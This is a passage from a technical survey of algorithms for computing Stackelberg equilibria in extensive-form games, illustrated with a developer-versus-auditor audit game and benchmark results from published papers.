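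For the three-round audit, the program has about 23,000 variables, of which 1,885 must be 0 or 1. Its size grows in proportion to the tree, but solving it can still take exponential time because a solver may have to try a great many combinations of zeros and ones. Anyone can check a proposed solution to the program quickly, so the problem is in NP. It is also NP-hard, which makes it NP-complete.

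Bošanský and Čermák tested the program on random games of up to five moves per player. On games with 4,000 follower strategies, it took 225 milliseconds, while converting the tree into a payoff table and solving one linear program per strategy took more than 80 minutes. They also tested it on a search game, in which two patrols try to catch an intruder who leaves tracks and can stop to erase them. With five steps, the new program took 676 seconds and the payoff-table method took 7,764 seconds.

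Games also took longer to solve when the players' interests conflicted more. In the random games, the players' payoffs had a correlation of −0.5, where −1 would be a zero-sum game. With a correlation of −0.8, the time rose to 410 milliseconds, and with −0.2 it fell to 193. This is mildly encouraging for audits, where both sides gain from the approval of a safe system.

### Letting the developer send recommendations

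The problem becomes easier if the leader may also recommend actions to the follower. In a Stackelberg extensive-form correlated equilibrium (SEFCE), the leader draws recommendations at random and reveals each one only when the follower reaches the decision it concerns. The leader's later actions can depend on what it recommended. The follower knows how the leader draws the recommendations, and the leader must draw them so that the follower never gains by disobeying.

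Bošanský and colleagues give an example in which this raises the leader's payoff. As an audit, it starts with the auditor deciding whether to take the job. Turning it down is worth 2 to the auditor and, say, nothing to the developer. If the auditor accepts, it chooses a narrow or a broad review, and the developer then responds in one of two ways. The payoffs are again developer first:

| | Developer's first response | Developer's second response |
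|---|---|---|
| **Narrow review** | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **Broad review** | 0, 1 | 1, 3 |

With an ordinary commitment, the developer has to offer the auditor at least 2, or the auditor will turn down the job. In a narrow review, the developer can do this only by always giving the second response, which earns the developer nothing. In a broad review, the second response gives the auditor 3 and the developer 1. The developer can therefore get at most 1, even if it mixes its responses.

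If the developer can make recommendations, it can promise to toss a coin once the auditor has accepted. On heads, it recommends a narrow review and mixes its two responses equally, which gives the developer 2 and the auditor 1 on average. On tails, it recommends a broad review and plays the second response, which gives the developer 1 and the auditor 3. Before the toss, the developer expects 1.5 and the auditor expects 2, which is just enough for the auditor to accept.

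The auditor also has no reason to disobey. If it ignores a recommendation for a narrow review and carries out a broad one, the developer gives the first response and the auditor gets 1, the same as if it had obeyed. If it ignores a recommendation for a broad review, the developer's first response leaves the auditor with 0 instead of 3.

The example depends on the auditor accepting the job before it learns the result of the toss. If it learned the result first, it would turn down the job after heads, because a narrow review is worth only 1 to it. Recommendations help here also because the auditor decides early, although they never help against a single follower in a one-round game. The developer earns less from the broad review, but if it dropped that review, the auditor would no longer accept.

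Recommendations make the computation easier because they allow compromises that an ordinary commitment can't reach. In the knapsack game, the developer must make a threat in full or not at all, because a partial threat wins no concession. With recommendations, it can demand a concession in, say, 30% of the cases where that dispute comes up. It then only has to rank the concessions by their value per unit of loss to the auditor and demand them in that order until the auditor will accept no further loss.

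Even if an independent auditor would refuse such recommendations, they help compute ordinary commitments. An ordinary commitment is the special case in which the recommendation at each information set never varies, so the SEFCE payoff is an upper limit on what the developer can get without recommendations. A developer whose simple policy already comes close to that limit has little reason to look for a better one.

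### Working back to the ordinary commitment

*Using Correlated Strategies for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2016) turns this upper limit into an exact method. It first gives a linear program for the SEFCE in games with hidden moves but no chance events. The program's main unknowns are the joint probabilities that the leader plays one sequence while recommending another to the follower. It needs these only for pairs of sequences that are relevant to each other's decisions. In the three-round audit, that is at most 4,809 × 1,885 pairs, or about 9 million. The program is therefore much larger than Bošanský and Čermák's, but it has no yes-or-no variables.

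The method then removes the advantage of varying the recommendations, using a technique called branch and bound:

1. Solve the linear program and look for information sets where the follower sometimes gets one recommendation and sometimes another.
2. If there are none, the solution is an ordinary commitment. Keep it if it is the best found so far.
3. Otherwise, take the conflicting information set nearest the start of the game. Make one copy of the problem for each action there, and require the leader to recommend only that action in that copy.
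4. Continue with the copy that has the highest upper limit, and stop when no remaining copy could beat the best ordinary commitment found.

In the example, the first program yields 1.5 and recommends both reviews, so the method makes two copies. The copy that allows only broad reviews yields 1, and the one that allows only narrow reviews yields 0, so the best ordinary commitment is worth 1. The method solves three linear programs here, as many as the auditor has strategies, so it saves no work. In a large game it can save a great deal, because it makes copies only for information sets where the recommendations differ.

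With chance moves, the original linear program would let the leader react to events it hasn't seen. Čermák and colleagues add constraints that prevent this whenever the recommendations agree. The program no longer computes an exact SEFCE, but its value is still an upper limit, and the search still ends at the SSE. The method could therefore handle an audit with random test results.

Čermák and colleagues also tried two versions that add yes-or-no variables where recommendations conflict, instead of making copies. One adds them only at the conflicting set nearest the start, and the other at all conflicting sets at once. They ran all three versions and the 2015 program on 844 random games with between 300,000 and 3 million follower strategies:

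| Method | Solved within 1 second | Solved within 30 seconds | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 program | 2 | 151 | 2.5 hours |
| Separate copies | 583 | 828 | 773 seconds |
| Yes-or-no variables at one set | 483 | 834 | 146 seconds |
| Yes-or-no variables at all conflicting sets | 529 | 839 | 57 seconds |

Making copies solved the most games within a second but was slowest on the hardest ones. It works best when only a few information sets have conflicting recommendations, which tends to happen when the leader would gain little from recommendations. Adding variables at every conflicting set was the most reliable method and the fastest on average.

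Čermák and colleagues describe their speed-up as several orders of magnitude, which fits many of the random games but not the search game. In the six-step search game, the 2015 program took 42,261 seconds and the new versions took between 10,790 and 11,997, making them only about four times faster. The search game suits the 2015 program because the patrols have a huge number of strategies but the intruder has few, and the program needs yes-or-no variables only for the follower's sequences.

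The audit tree has the opposite shape from the search game, with about 10⁴⁰ reduced strategies for the auditor and about 5 × 10¹¹ for the developer, so the newer method should have a larger advantage here. How much larger is hard to predict, because the audit tree has far more follower strategies than any of the test games, which had at most about 10⁷, but fewer nodes than the largest test game.

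## How double oracle works, and why it can stop at the wrong answer

The exact methods for the three-round audit all start from the complete game tree. Double oracle instead starts from a few strategies and adds others only when a player would gain by switching to them. Each player has an oracle, which finds that player's best response in the full game to a given strategy of the other player. A best response is usually much easier to compute than an equilibrium, because the other player's behaviour is fixed. In the audit, one backward pass through the tree finds the auditor's best response to a known developer policy, even though the auditor has about 10⁴⁰ reduced strategies.

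### The algorithm and its guarantee

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, developed the method for a robot that has to cross a building while an adversary places hidden sensors. The game is zero-sum. The robot has far too many possible paths to list, but a standard shortest-path algorithm quickly finds the best path against any given mixture of sensor positions. The search works as follows:

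1. Pick any one strategy for each player. These form the restricted game.
2. Find an equilibrium of the restricted game, for example by linear programming.
3. For each player, find a best response to the other's equilibrium strategy, choosing from all the strategies in the full game.
4. If the restricted game already contains both best responses, stop. Otherwise add the new ones and go back to step 2.

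Take the zero-sum game in which the developer strengthens safeguard A or B and the auditor tests one of them. The developer gets 1 if the auditor tests a strong safeguard and −1 if it tests a weak one. Suppose the developer can also strengthen neither, which always gives it −1. A search that starts with the developer strengthening A and the auditor testing A takes three rounds:

| Round | Developer's strategies | Auditor's strategies | Developer's payoff in the restricted game | Developer's best response | Auditor's best response |
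|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | test A | 1 | A, for 1 | test B, leaving −1 |
| 2 | A | test A, test B | −1 | B, for 1 | test B, leaving −1 |
| 3 | A, B | test A, test B | 0 | A or B, for 0 | either test, leaving 0 |

In the third round, each side chooses between two options with equal probability and neither can do better by switching, so the search stops. It never adds the developer's option of strengthening neither safeguard, because that is not a best response to anything the auditor might do.

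The last two columns also explain why the answer is correct. Let v be the value of the full game to the developer. Let U be what the developer gets from its best response to the auditor's current strategy, and L what it gets when the auditor best-responds to the developer's current strategy. Then

L ≤ v ≤ U

because the developer can guarantee itself L by keeping its current strategy, and the auditor can hold it to U by keeping its own. If neither best response is new, neither can improve on the restricted equilibrium, so L and U both equal the payoff in that equilibrium, and v must equal it too. The two strategies then form an equilibrium of the full game.

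In a finite game, the search always ends, because every round before the last adds at least one strategy. At worst it adds every strategy, which takes longer than solving the full game directly. A user can stop early, once U − L is small enough, because the current answer is at most that far from v. In a zero-sum game, the leader's best commitment is one of its Nash strategies, so the same search also finds that commitment.

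McMahan and colleagues compared double oracle with solving the whole problem as a single linear program. On a map of 54 by 45 squares with 32 possible sensor placements, double oracle took 1.9 seconds and 15 rounds, and the linear program took 56.8 seconds. On a map of 135 by 113 squares with 92 placements, double oracle took 18.3 seconds and the linear program took 8,713 seconds. The second comparison somewhat overstates double oracle's advantage, because the linear program was running out of memory on a computer with 512 megabytes. But double oracle was also much faster where memory was not a problem.

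These savings depend on the equilibrium giving positive probability to only a few strategies (a small support), because the restricted game must eventually contain all of them. In large random games of one common type, an equilibrium uses about half of all strategies, so double oracle can leave out at most about half.

### Adding parts of a plan instead of whole plans

In a game tree, a strategy is a plan for every situation the player might face. Plain double oracle adds one whole plan per player in each round and mixes only between whole plans, which can be very wasteful. *XDO* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the first player picks one of two games of rock-paper-scissors and both players then play it. The second player needs a move for each game, so it has 3 × 3 = 9 plans. Plain double oracle added all nine in 122 of 150 trials. With ten games to choose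 from, the second player would have 59,049 plans.

*Double-oracle Algorithm for Computing an Exact Nash Equilibrium...* (Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) adds sequences of actions instead. Its restricted game is a pruned version of the tree, solved with the sequence-form linear program. New sequences can combine with old ones to reach a position where the restricted game has no next action. In the audit, for instance, the developer's new best response might include a report of serious concerns when the auditor's restricted strategies contain no test to follow such a report. The linear program would treat this position as an ending worth 0, and the search might stop too soon.

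Bošanský and colleagues turn each dead end into a temporary ending. To give it a value, they assume that the player due to move there follows a fixed default plan, and calculate the most the opponent could get against that plan. This value is at least as good for the opponent as the true one, so it is at least as bad for the player due to move. If play reaches the dead end, that player therefore has a reason to add a proper continuation wherever one would help. The method requires a zero-sum game, because in other games a value that is too high for one player may not be too low for the other.

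The tests covered the search game with patrols and an intruder, and simplified poker. In the largest search games, the restricted game grew to only 0.1% to 0.4% of the full game. In one search game with detailed timings, double oracle took about 34 seconds and the full linear program took 278. An earlier version, which filled each dead end with extra sequences, spent more than 1,000 seconds just adding those sequences.

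In poker, players need to bluff and vary their bets, so the equilibrium has a larger support. In tests with more cards, double oracle built 44% to 65% of the game and took 2 to 10 times as long as the full linear program. With more rounds of raising and more bet sizes, it built only 2% to 5% of the largest games that both methods could solve. It also solved games for which the linear program ran out of memory. *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (2014), a later journal article, reports the same pattern on patrolling, board and card games. Double oracle saved time when the support was small, and used much less memory even when it was large.

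XDO, the algorithm that McAleer and colleagues propose, expands the restricted game faster. At each information set, a player can use any action that one of their collected plans takes there, and can mix those actions independently of the other sets. Every round of XDO except the last adds at least one new action, so XDO would need fewer than 6,700 rounds to solve a zero-sum version of the three-round audit, which has 4,808 developer actions and 1,884 auditor actions across all information sets. For plain double oracle, the only general limit on the number of rounds is the number of plans.

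McAleer and colleagues tested XDO on Leduc poker, a small game with two betting rounds. XDO's strategies after 7 iterations were harder to exploit than plain double oracle's after 150, measured by how much the players could gain by switching to best responses. McAleer and colleagues also note that in games where most actions matter, solving the original game from the start is faster.

Even when double oracle needs few rounds, each round can take a lot of work. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (Tang, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) shows that XDO's total work can grow exponentially with the number of information sets. XDO solves each restricted game to twice the precision of the one before, and each doubling requires about four times as many steps, so after ten expansions a round may take about a million times as many steps. The paper's alternative looks for new best responses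 after a fixed number of steps, such as 50, without waiting for a precise solution. Its total work grows only polynomially, and on Leduc poker it was much faster than XDO and slightly better than a leading method that works on the whole game tree.

Researchers are still speeding up double oracle for zero-sum games. Some versions learn the players' mixtures gradually and restart the learning whenever a new strategy is added. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) avoids the restart by giving each new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the beginning. Calculating this weight takes little computation because a strategy's total past payoff depends only on the opponent's average play so far.

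### Games that need exponentially many rounds

In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) proved the first results on how slow plain double oracle can be. In one of their games, two players each pick a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. In equilibrium, each player needs only one strategy, which is to pick n − 1. But the best response to any mixture of numbers is at most one above the largest number in it, so the search climbs one number at a time. From a random start, it takes a number of rounds proportional to n. If players enter their numbers one binary digit at a time, they can choose among a billion numbers in 30 steps, so a game with a short description can require hundreds of millions of rounds.

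The theorems differ in what they assume about where the algorithm starts and how it breaks ties. Under a worst-case assumption about ties, the algorithm picks whichever of the available equilibria or best responses delays it most.

| Game | Type | Assumptions | Strategies each player needs in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a string of digits | zero-sum, visible positions | none | exponentially many |
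| Bigger number | zero-sum, hidden positions | random start | one |
| Bigger number without the bonus | zero-sum, visible positions | random start, worst-case best responses | one |
| One step higher | general-sum tree, hidden moves | worst-case start and restricted equilibria | one |
| Matching pennies among easier games | zero-sum tree, visible positions | worst case throughout | two |

The result for the first game applies only to exact solutions, because double oracle quickly finds a good approximation in that game. The first three games are not trees, because different histories can lead to the same position. This keeps their descriptions short, whereas a tree that listed every history would be exponentially large. The last two games are more relevant to an audit because their trees stay small while the number of rounds double oracle needs grows exponentially.

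The general-sum tree is a version of a game in which each player gains by picking a number exactly one higher than the other's. Both get nothing if they pick the same number, and both lose if the numbers are further apart. If the search starts at 0 and always selects the equilibrium in which both pick the highest number available so far, it has to add every number in turn. The tree stays small because the players give only one digit of their numbers in each play, and chance determines which one. A plan still has to specify every digit, so the number of plans doubles with each extra digit. Plans in a multi-round audit likewise cover many situations, only a few of which arise.

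These are worst cases, and Zhang and Sandholm report that double oracle usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds to find strong strategies, even in games too large to list. They leave open whether a tree can force exponentially many rounds without worst-case choices. In zero-sum trees, sequence-form double oracle and XDO both avoid needing exponentially many rounds. For general games, *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) still describes a limit on the number of rounds as challenging to obtain.

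### Why the search misses the best commitment

A slow search can at least be left to run for longer. In a Stackelberg game, double oracle can also stop quickly at the wrong answer, as the evidence example shows:

| | Restrict | Approve |
|---|---|---|
| **No file** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **File** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose the search starts with No file and Restrict. These are best responses to each other, so neither oracle finds anything new, and the search stops after one round with a payoff of 1 for the developer. It misses the commitment to compile the file half the time, which makes Approve a best response and gives the developer 2.5.

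The error can be much larger. If approval were worth 100 units instead of 2 more to the developer than a restriction, the best commitment would yield 100.5, but the search would still stop at 1.

Solving each restricted game for the leader's best commitment instead of a Nash equilibrium makes no difference here, because the restricted game contains only one strategy for each player. Starting from No file and Approve doesn't help either. The search then adds Restrict but never File, because File lowers the developer's payoff by 1 whatever the auditor does and so is never a best response. With this change, the search finds the 2.5 only if it starts with File among its strategies.

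In the release example, by contrast, the remedy works from every starting pair. Fast is the developer's best response to a light review and Safe its best response to a deep one, so the search eventually adds both and can then find the commitment worth 3.5. Whether double oracle succeeds therefore depends on whether the strategies in the best commitment are also best responses to something the auditor does during the search.

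Leaving out strategies that are never best responses is harmless in a zero-sum game, where the developer loses nothing by ignoring the option of strengthening neither safeguard. In a general-sum game, such a strategy can be valuable because of how the follower reacts to it. The developer's oracle misses this value because it compares the developer's options against a fixed auditor response. If that response is Restrict, compiling a file only lowers the developer's payoff.

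*The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024) divides the leader's possible commitments into regions by the follower's best response. In the evidence example, the developer gains by moving from the region where the auditor's best response is Restrict to the one where it is Approve, but the developer's oracle doesn't account for this change in the auditor's response.

The stopping test has the same flaw. It checks for mutual best responses, so it correctly identifies a Nash equilibrium, even in a general-sum game. But it can't show whether the leader would gain by committing to a different strategy that changes the follower's response.

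If commitment gives the leader a higher payoff than any Nash equilibrium, the SSE can't be a pair of mutual best responses, because it would then be a Nash equilibrium itself. The leader must therefore be able to gain by deviating from its best commitment. In the evidence example, it gains by no longer compiling files. A stopping test that requires that neither player can gain by deviating would accept the answer worth 1 and reject the one worth 2.5.

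The problem also occurs in game trees. Černý, Bošanský and Kiekintveld (2018), in *Incremental Strategy Generation for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, state that adding best-response sequences does not converge to an SSE in general-sum trees. A multi-round policy may depend on promises that are burdensome to keep, such as spending a month fixing whatever the auditor finds. Once the auditor has chosen its tests, the developer's best response is to skip the repairs if they take more effort than they are worth to it. The oracle would therefore leave out the promise, even if making that promise would have led the auditor to choose tests that suit the developer better.

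In some general-sum games, searching for a Nash equilibrium is enough to find the best commitment. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in security games where guards can skip any stop on their schedules, every SSE strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy. In a class that includes the airport game behind ARMOR, the solution is also unique, so any Nash equilibrium gives the defender its SSE strategy. In these games, guarding a target always helps the defender if that target is attacked. Compiling a file never helps the developer directly, so the result doesn't apply to the evidence example. The result can also fail when an attacker can hit several targets at once, much as an auditor may probe several safeguards in a single review.

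### What the auditor's oracle can still do

The auditor's oracle remains useful because the auditor responds to a fixed commitment. For any policy the developer might announce, the oracle finds the auditor's best response and shows whether the response the developer wants is among the best. The oracle must also break ties in the developer's favor, as a strong Stackelberg equilibrium requires.

The oracle can also generate the constraints of the linear program for one target response. Suppose the target is Approve. With no constraints on the auditor's behaviour, the solution is for the developer never to compile a file, which gives the developer a payoff of 3. The auditor's oracle then finds that Restrict would be better for the auditor, so the program adds the constraint that Approve must be at least as good for the auditor as Restrict. The new solution is to compile the file half of the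 time, for a payoff of 2.5. The oracle now finds nothing better for the auditor than Approve, so this is the best commitment for that target. The method is sound because missing constraints can only overstate the developer's payoff, and the oracle finds any constraint that the current solution violates.

A search that relies on the auditor's oracle alone can also stop at the wrong answer. Suppose the restricted game contains both of the developer's actions but only Restrict for the auditor. The developer's best commitment is then No file, the auditor's best response is still Restrict, and the search stops at 1 again. It never looks for a commitment that would lead the auditor to choose Approve. This can't happen in zero-sum games, because leaving out a follower response can only make the leader's payoff look too high. Afiouni and colleagues use this fact to compute commitments with few actions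 in zero-sum games where only the follower has a large set of strategies. When their search stops, the commitment is within a chosen distance of the best one.

A search for a Stackelberg commitment therefore needs a way to choose target responses and a different way to generate the leader's strategies. For example, *Double-oracle sampling method for Stackelberg Equilibrium approximation in general-sum extensive-form games* (Karwowski and Mańdziuk, 2019) samples target responses and, for each one, looks for the leader's best strategy among those that keep that target optimal for the follower.

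## Strategy generation made for Stackelberg games: algorithms and results

Double oracle misses the best commitment in the evidence example because it ignores File's effect on the auditor's choice. Černý and colleagues tried to account for such effects in game trees, first with a linear program's dual values and then with simplified versions of the unexplored parts of the tree. Karwowski and Mańdziuk worked backwards from sampled follower strategies instead of using linear programming.

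### Adding leader sequences by reduced cost

Solving a linear program also gives a dual value for each constraint, which is how much the objective would gain per unit if the constraint were loosened slightly. A search can use these values to score a variable that the program doesn't contain yet. The variable's reduced cost is its direct contribution to the objective, plus the gain from the constraints it loosens, minus the loss from those it tightens. If the reduced cost is positive, adding the variable may improve the solution.

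In the evidence example, searching by reduced cost finds the strategy that double oracle misses. Suppose the restricted game contains only No file for the developer and both rulings for the auditor. The developer gets 1, because the auditor has no reason to approve. If the auditor tolerated a small loss, the developer could shift some probability from Restrict to Approve and gain 3 − 1 = 2 per unit, so the auditor's constraint has a dual value of 2. Pairing File with Approve gives the developer 2 per unit of probability and displaces an outcome worth 1. It also loosens the auditor's constraint by one unit, which is worth another 2. The reduced cost is 2 − 1 + 2 = 3, so the search adds File and then finds the commitment worth 2.5.

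Solvers for one-round security games already used this technique. Černý and colleagues applied it to game trees, using the linear program for commitments with recommendations (SEFCE). Their search starts with one complete plan for the leader and every follower sequence relevant to that plan. After each solution, it computes the reduced cost of every missing leader sequence and adds those for which it is positive. Branch and bound then turns the result into an ordinary commitment, and the search checks for missing sequences again after each new restriction.

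The restricted game often grew as large as the original. Černý and colleagues show why with a small tree in which the leader first goes left or right. The leader can get 1 on the left but at most 0.5 on the right. The search starts on the left with a solution already worth 1, so it could stop at once. Instead, it adds four leader sequences in the first round and the remaining two in the second, which rebuilds the whole tree.

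The search can overvalue a sequence because payoffs appear only at the endings. When it scores a sequence that goes right and collects 0.5, the program has no constraints for that part of the tree, and therefore no dual value for the probability of getting there. The search then counts the full 0.5 as gain. Černý and colleagues tried adding only the sequences with the highest reduced costs, and starting from the leader's best ending or from a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum version of the game, but neither change helped much.

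### Replacing subtrees with gadgets

Černý and colleagues' second method gives unexplored subtrees a provisional value by using a "gadget", which replaces everything below one of the leader's decisions with a direct choice among some of the endings there. A single number would not be enough, because the leader may want to use the same subtree to reward the follower in one case and to threaten the follower in another.

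For each payoff the follower might get, the gadget keeps only the endings that give the leader the most, allowing for mixtures. For example, suppose the developer leads and a subtree has four endings, worth (0, 0), (5, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 4) to the developer and auditor respectively. An equal mixture of (5, 2) and (2, 4) gives the auditor 3 and the developer 3.5, so the gadget can drop (1, 3). It keeps (0, 0), although neither side wants it, because the developer may need it as a threat.

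The search then works as follows:

1. Write out the tree from the start to the leader's next decision on each branch, and put a gadget at each of those decisions.
2. Solve the SEFCE program for this smaller game.
3. Find the gadgets that the solution reaches with positive probability. If there are none, stop.
4. Replace each of these gadgets with the real moves down to the leader's next decision on each branch, put new gadgets there, and go back to step 2.

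In a gadget, the leader can pick any ending, but in the subtree it replaces, the follower also moves and may not cooperate. Each solution therefore gives an upper bound on the leader's payoff in the full game. Once a solution uses no gadgets, the leader can carry it out in the full game, so it is optimal.

Building a gadget still requires examining every ending below it. The method reduces the work of solving the linear program, whose size grows with the square of the tree's size, but not the work of reading the tree.

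### A shortcut that misses an optimum of 5

The upper bound holds only if the restricted game is closed on the follower's information sets, meaning that if it contains one position from a set, it contains every position in that set. If some positions stay inside gadgets, the leader can't use their probabilities to influence the follower's choice, and the solution may underestimate the game's value.

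Černý and colleagues give a counterexample to the shortcut of expanding only the gadgets that the solution uses. As an audit, it has the developer choose an ambitious or a modest release and then settle a detail of it. The auditor sees neither choice and picks a light or a deep review. If the developer settles the detail in its own favour, the payoffs are:

| | Light | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| **Ambitious** | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |
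| **Modest** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

A developer that always makes the ambitious release faces a deep review and gets 1. If it commits to making each release half the time, the auditor expects 0.5 from either review. The auditor then breaks the tie in favour of Light, and the developer gets 5.

The shortcut starts with one gadget for each release. The ambitious gadget seems to offer the developer 10, so the solution uses it and the search expands it. The auditor can now choose, but only after an ambitious release, so it picks a deep review and the developer gets 1. The modest gadget offers the developer 0, so the solution never uses it, and the search stops with a developer payoff of 1. The exact method would have expanded both gadgets, because the auditor's information set covers both releases. Like File, the modest release always directly reduces the developer's payoff and can benefit the developer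 only through its effect on the auditor.

Keeping information sets whole can add many positions to the search. In the three-round audit, each of the auditor's third-round information sets has eight positions, so a search that needs one position has to add the other seven. *Anchoring Theory in Sequential Stackelberg Games* (Karwowski, Mańdziuk and Żychowski, 2019) points out that Černý and colleagues judged the exact method to be of limited use and tested only a heuristic version. The heuristic takes the shortcut above. It also drops endings from a gadget if they add little to what the leader could get by mixing the neighbouring ones, and it subtracts a penalty from the leader's payoffs inside gadgets to offset the gadgets' overestimates of what the leader can get.

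The SEFCE program that Černý and colleagues use also assumes that the game has no chance moves, which would exclude random test results. *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (Zhang and Cheng, 2024) shows how to compute an SEFCE in polynomial time in games with chance, but the players take turns and both see the state, so the result does not cover an audit with a hidden configuration.

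### Tests on Flip It games

Černý and colleagues tested the heuristic on Flip It, a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for control of a computer network. In each round, both players choose one machine to seize. An attempt succeeds if the machine's current owner isn't defending it in that round and the machine is either open to the public or reachable from one the player already controls. Each attempt lowers a player's payoff, and holding machines raises it. Flip It is a hard test for strategy generation because nearly every follower strategy is a best response to some leader strategy, so the algorithm can leave few of them out.

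The 140 test games lasted five rounds and had about 11 million nodes each. They used three small networks, labelled A, B and C here. In one version, the players learned after each round whether their attempt had succeeded and how many points they had. In the other, they saw only their own moves. The table shows the leader's median loss compared with the exact solution for different penalties, which are given as a share of the leader's largest payoff.

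| Network and information | Penalty 1% | Penalty 10% | Penalty 20% | Penalty 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, results visible | 0% | 0% | 2.42% | 3.23% |
| A, nothing visible | 0% | 0.72% | 1.77% | 2.55% |
| B, results visible | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 2.48% |
| B, nothing visible | 0% | 0.67% | 2.15% | 2.86% |
| C, results visible | 0% | 0.03% | 3.47% | 6.38% |
| C, nothing visible | 0% | 0.89% | 1.75% | 1.75% |

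On network C with visible results, the largest penalty reduced the final linear program to 2.8% of its full size, at a median loss of 6.38%. With milder penalties, the heuristic found exact solutions using as little as 8% of the full program. These losses are medians, so the loss may have been larger in up to half of the games in each group.

A smaller linear program did not always save much time. When the players on network C observed nothing, the final program was 3.3% of full size, but the speed-up was small. The auditor's counterpart in that game has larger information sets, and the gadgets contain many similar endings. The search expanded only a few gadgets in each round, so it had to solve many linear programs one after another.

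### Sampling the follower's response with O2UCT

In Karwowski and Mańdziuk's method, O2UCT, an outer loop generates a complete plan for the follower, and an inner loop searches for the leader's best commitment among those that make this plan a best response. Conitzer and Sandholm's method for one-round games divides the problem in the same way but solves a linear program for every follower strategy, whereas O2UCT samples the follower's strategies and solves each subproblem approximately.

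The outer loop builds a plan for the follower one information set at a time. It keeps a queue of information sets the follower might face, chooses an action at the first, adds the information sets that could come next, and continues until the queue is empty. Each plan is thus a path through a one-player game. O2UCT explores this game with UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search that most often revisits branches that have scored well but still tries others. A plan's score is the leader's payoff from the commitment that the inner loop finds for it.

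The inner loop takes the sampled plan as its target:

1. Start with a sequence of leader moves that does well against the target.
2. Ask the follower's oracle whether another plan would pay the follower more.
3. If so, shift the leader's probabilities towards moves that favour the target over that other plan, and return to step 2.
4. If not, record the commitment, shift the probabilities towards moves that pay the leader more, and return to step 2.

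The loop stops after 5,000 improvement attempts, or earlier if 500 in a row bring almost no gain. It drops a target after 10,000 consecutive corrections fail to make that target a best response. Each adjustment also has a 30% chance, at each decision the leader's strategy covers, of adding an untried move. A move like File can therefore enter the search without being a best response to anything.

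In the evidence example, suppose the outer loop samples Approve. The inner loop starts with No file, and the oracle returns Restrict as a better response for the auditor. Once File enters the strategy by chance, the corrections raise its probability until Approve is a best response. The improvements then lower it, because No file gives the developer a higher payoff. The probability of File oscillates around one half, and the best recorded payoff approaches 2.5. When the outer loop samples Restrict, the developer gets at most 1, so later samples favour Approve.

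The weak point is the follower's oracle. It stores up to 50 plans that were better for the follower in earlier checks, and tries those first. If none of them beats the target by more than 0.01, the oracle examines every pure strategy the follower has, which the paper's preprint calls "full enumeration". The stored plans therefore help the oracle reject a commitment quickly, but it still has to examine every pure strategy before accepting one.

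### Results on trees of up to a billion nodes

Karwowski and Mańdziuk compared O2UCT with two exact methods, Bošanský and Čermák's program and the later method of Čermák and colleagues, and with two settings of the gadget heuristic. They used three families of games:

- In warehouse games, a guard tries to catch an intruder before the intruder reaches a target.
- The modified warehouse games have payoffs further from zero-sum, with a correlation of −0.57 between the players' payoffs instead of −0.82.
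- The search games, with several patrols and an intruder who leaves tracks, are the ones Bošanský and Čermák used.

Each run had a 200-hour limit. The exact methods and the gadget heuristic could use all 256 GB of the computer's memory, while each O2UCT run had 8 GB.

O2UCT was the slowest method on small games. The exact methods began to fail at about 10⁷ nodes in the warehouse and search games, and at about 10⁶ in the modified warehouse games. At about 10⁷ nodes, they ran out of time on almost all the warehouse games, original and modified, and solved none of the search games. The methods based on linear programs also began to run out of memory at that size. The faster gadget setting solved 23 original and 13 modified warehouse games with about 10⁷ nodes, but none with about 10⁸. O2UCT finished every original and modified warehouse game at both sizes. It also produced results for trees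 of about 10⁹ nodes within its 8 GB of memory, although it ran slightly over the time limit.

These limits depend on the type of game as well as its size, since Černý and colleagues had exact solutions for Flip It games with 11 million nodes.

Where exact solutions were available, O2UCT's average payoffs were very close to optimal, while the gadget heuristic's fell visibly short in the larger games. No exact solutions were available for the largest trees, so it is unknown how close O2UCT came to the optimum there. Karwowski and Mańdziuk acknowledge that O2UCT is not guaranteed to find an optimal solution and that the running time of every method they tested, including their own, grew exponentially.

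The warehouse games are also unusually easy for an oracle that checks every follower strategy. The players don't see each other's moves, so an intruder's strategy is a route through the building. Each ending corresponds roughly to one route for the guard and one for the intruder. If both have about the same number of routes, each has only about 30,000 in a tree with a billion endings. The three-round audit has far fewer endings, but the auditor has about 10⁴⁰ reduced strategies. O2UCT could not list them all, so it would need an oracle that works backwards through the tree.

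### Evolving a population of commitments

*Evolution of Strategies in Sequential Security Games* (Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2021) describes EASG, a search method that imitates natural selection. It starts with 100 random pure strategies for the leader, then repeatedly combines pairs of strategies, makes random changes, and keeps mostly those that give the leader a higher payoff against the follower's best response. To combine two strategies, it merges their contents, halves all the probabilities and may discard some of the less likely moves. In the evidence example, combining File with No file can produce the best commitment in a single step. File doesn't have to be a best response to survive, because the mixture containing it gives the leader a higher payoff.

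The table shows the average and worst loss of three approximate methods on games with a known optimum, and how often each method found that optimum. Żychowski and Mańdziuk rescaled the Flip It payoffs to run from −1 to 1.

| Games and measure | Gadget heuristic | O2UCT | EASG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, average loss | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Warehouse, worst loss | 0.325 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| Warehouse, optimum found | 77% | 74% | 72% |
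| Search, average loss | 0.084 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Search, worst loss | 0.276 | 0.058 | 0.096 |
| Search, optimum found | 43% | 37% | 47% |
| Flip It, average loss | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
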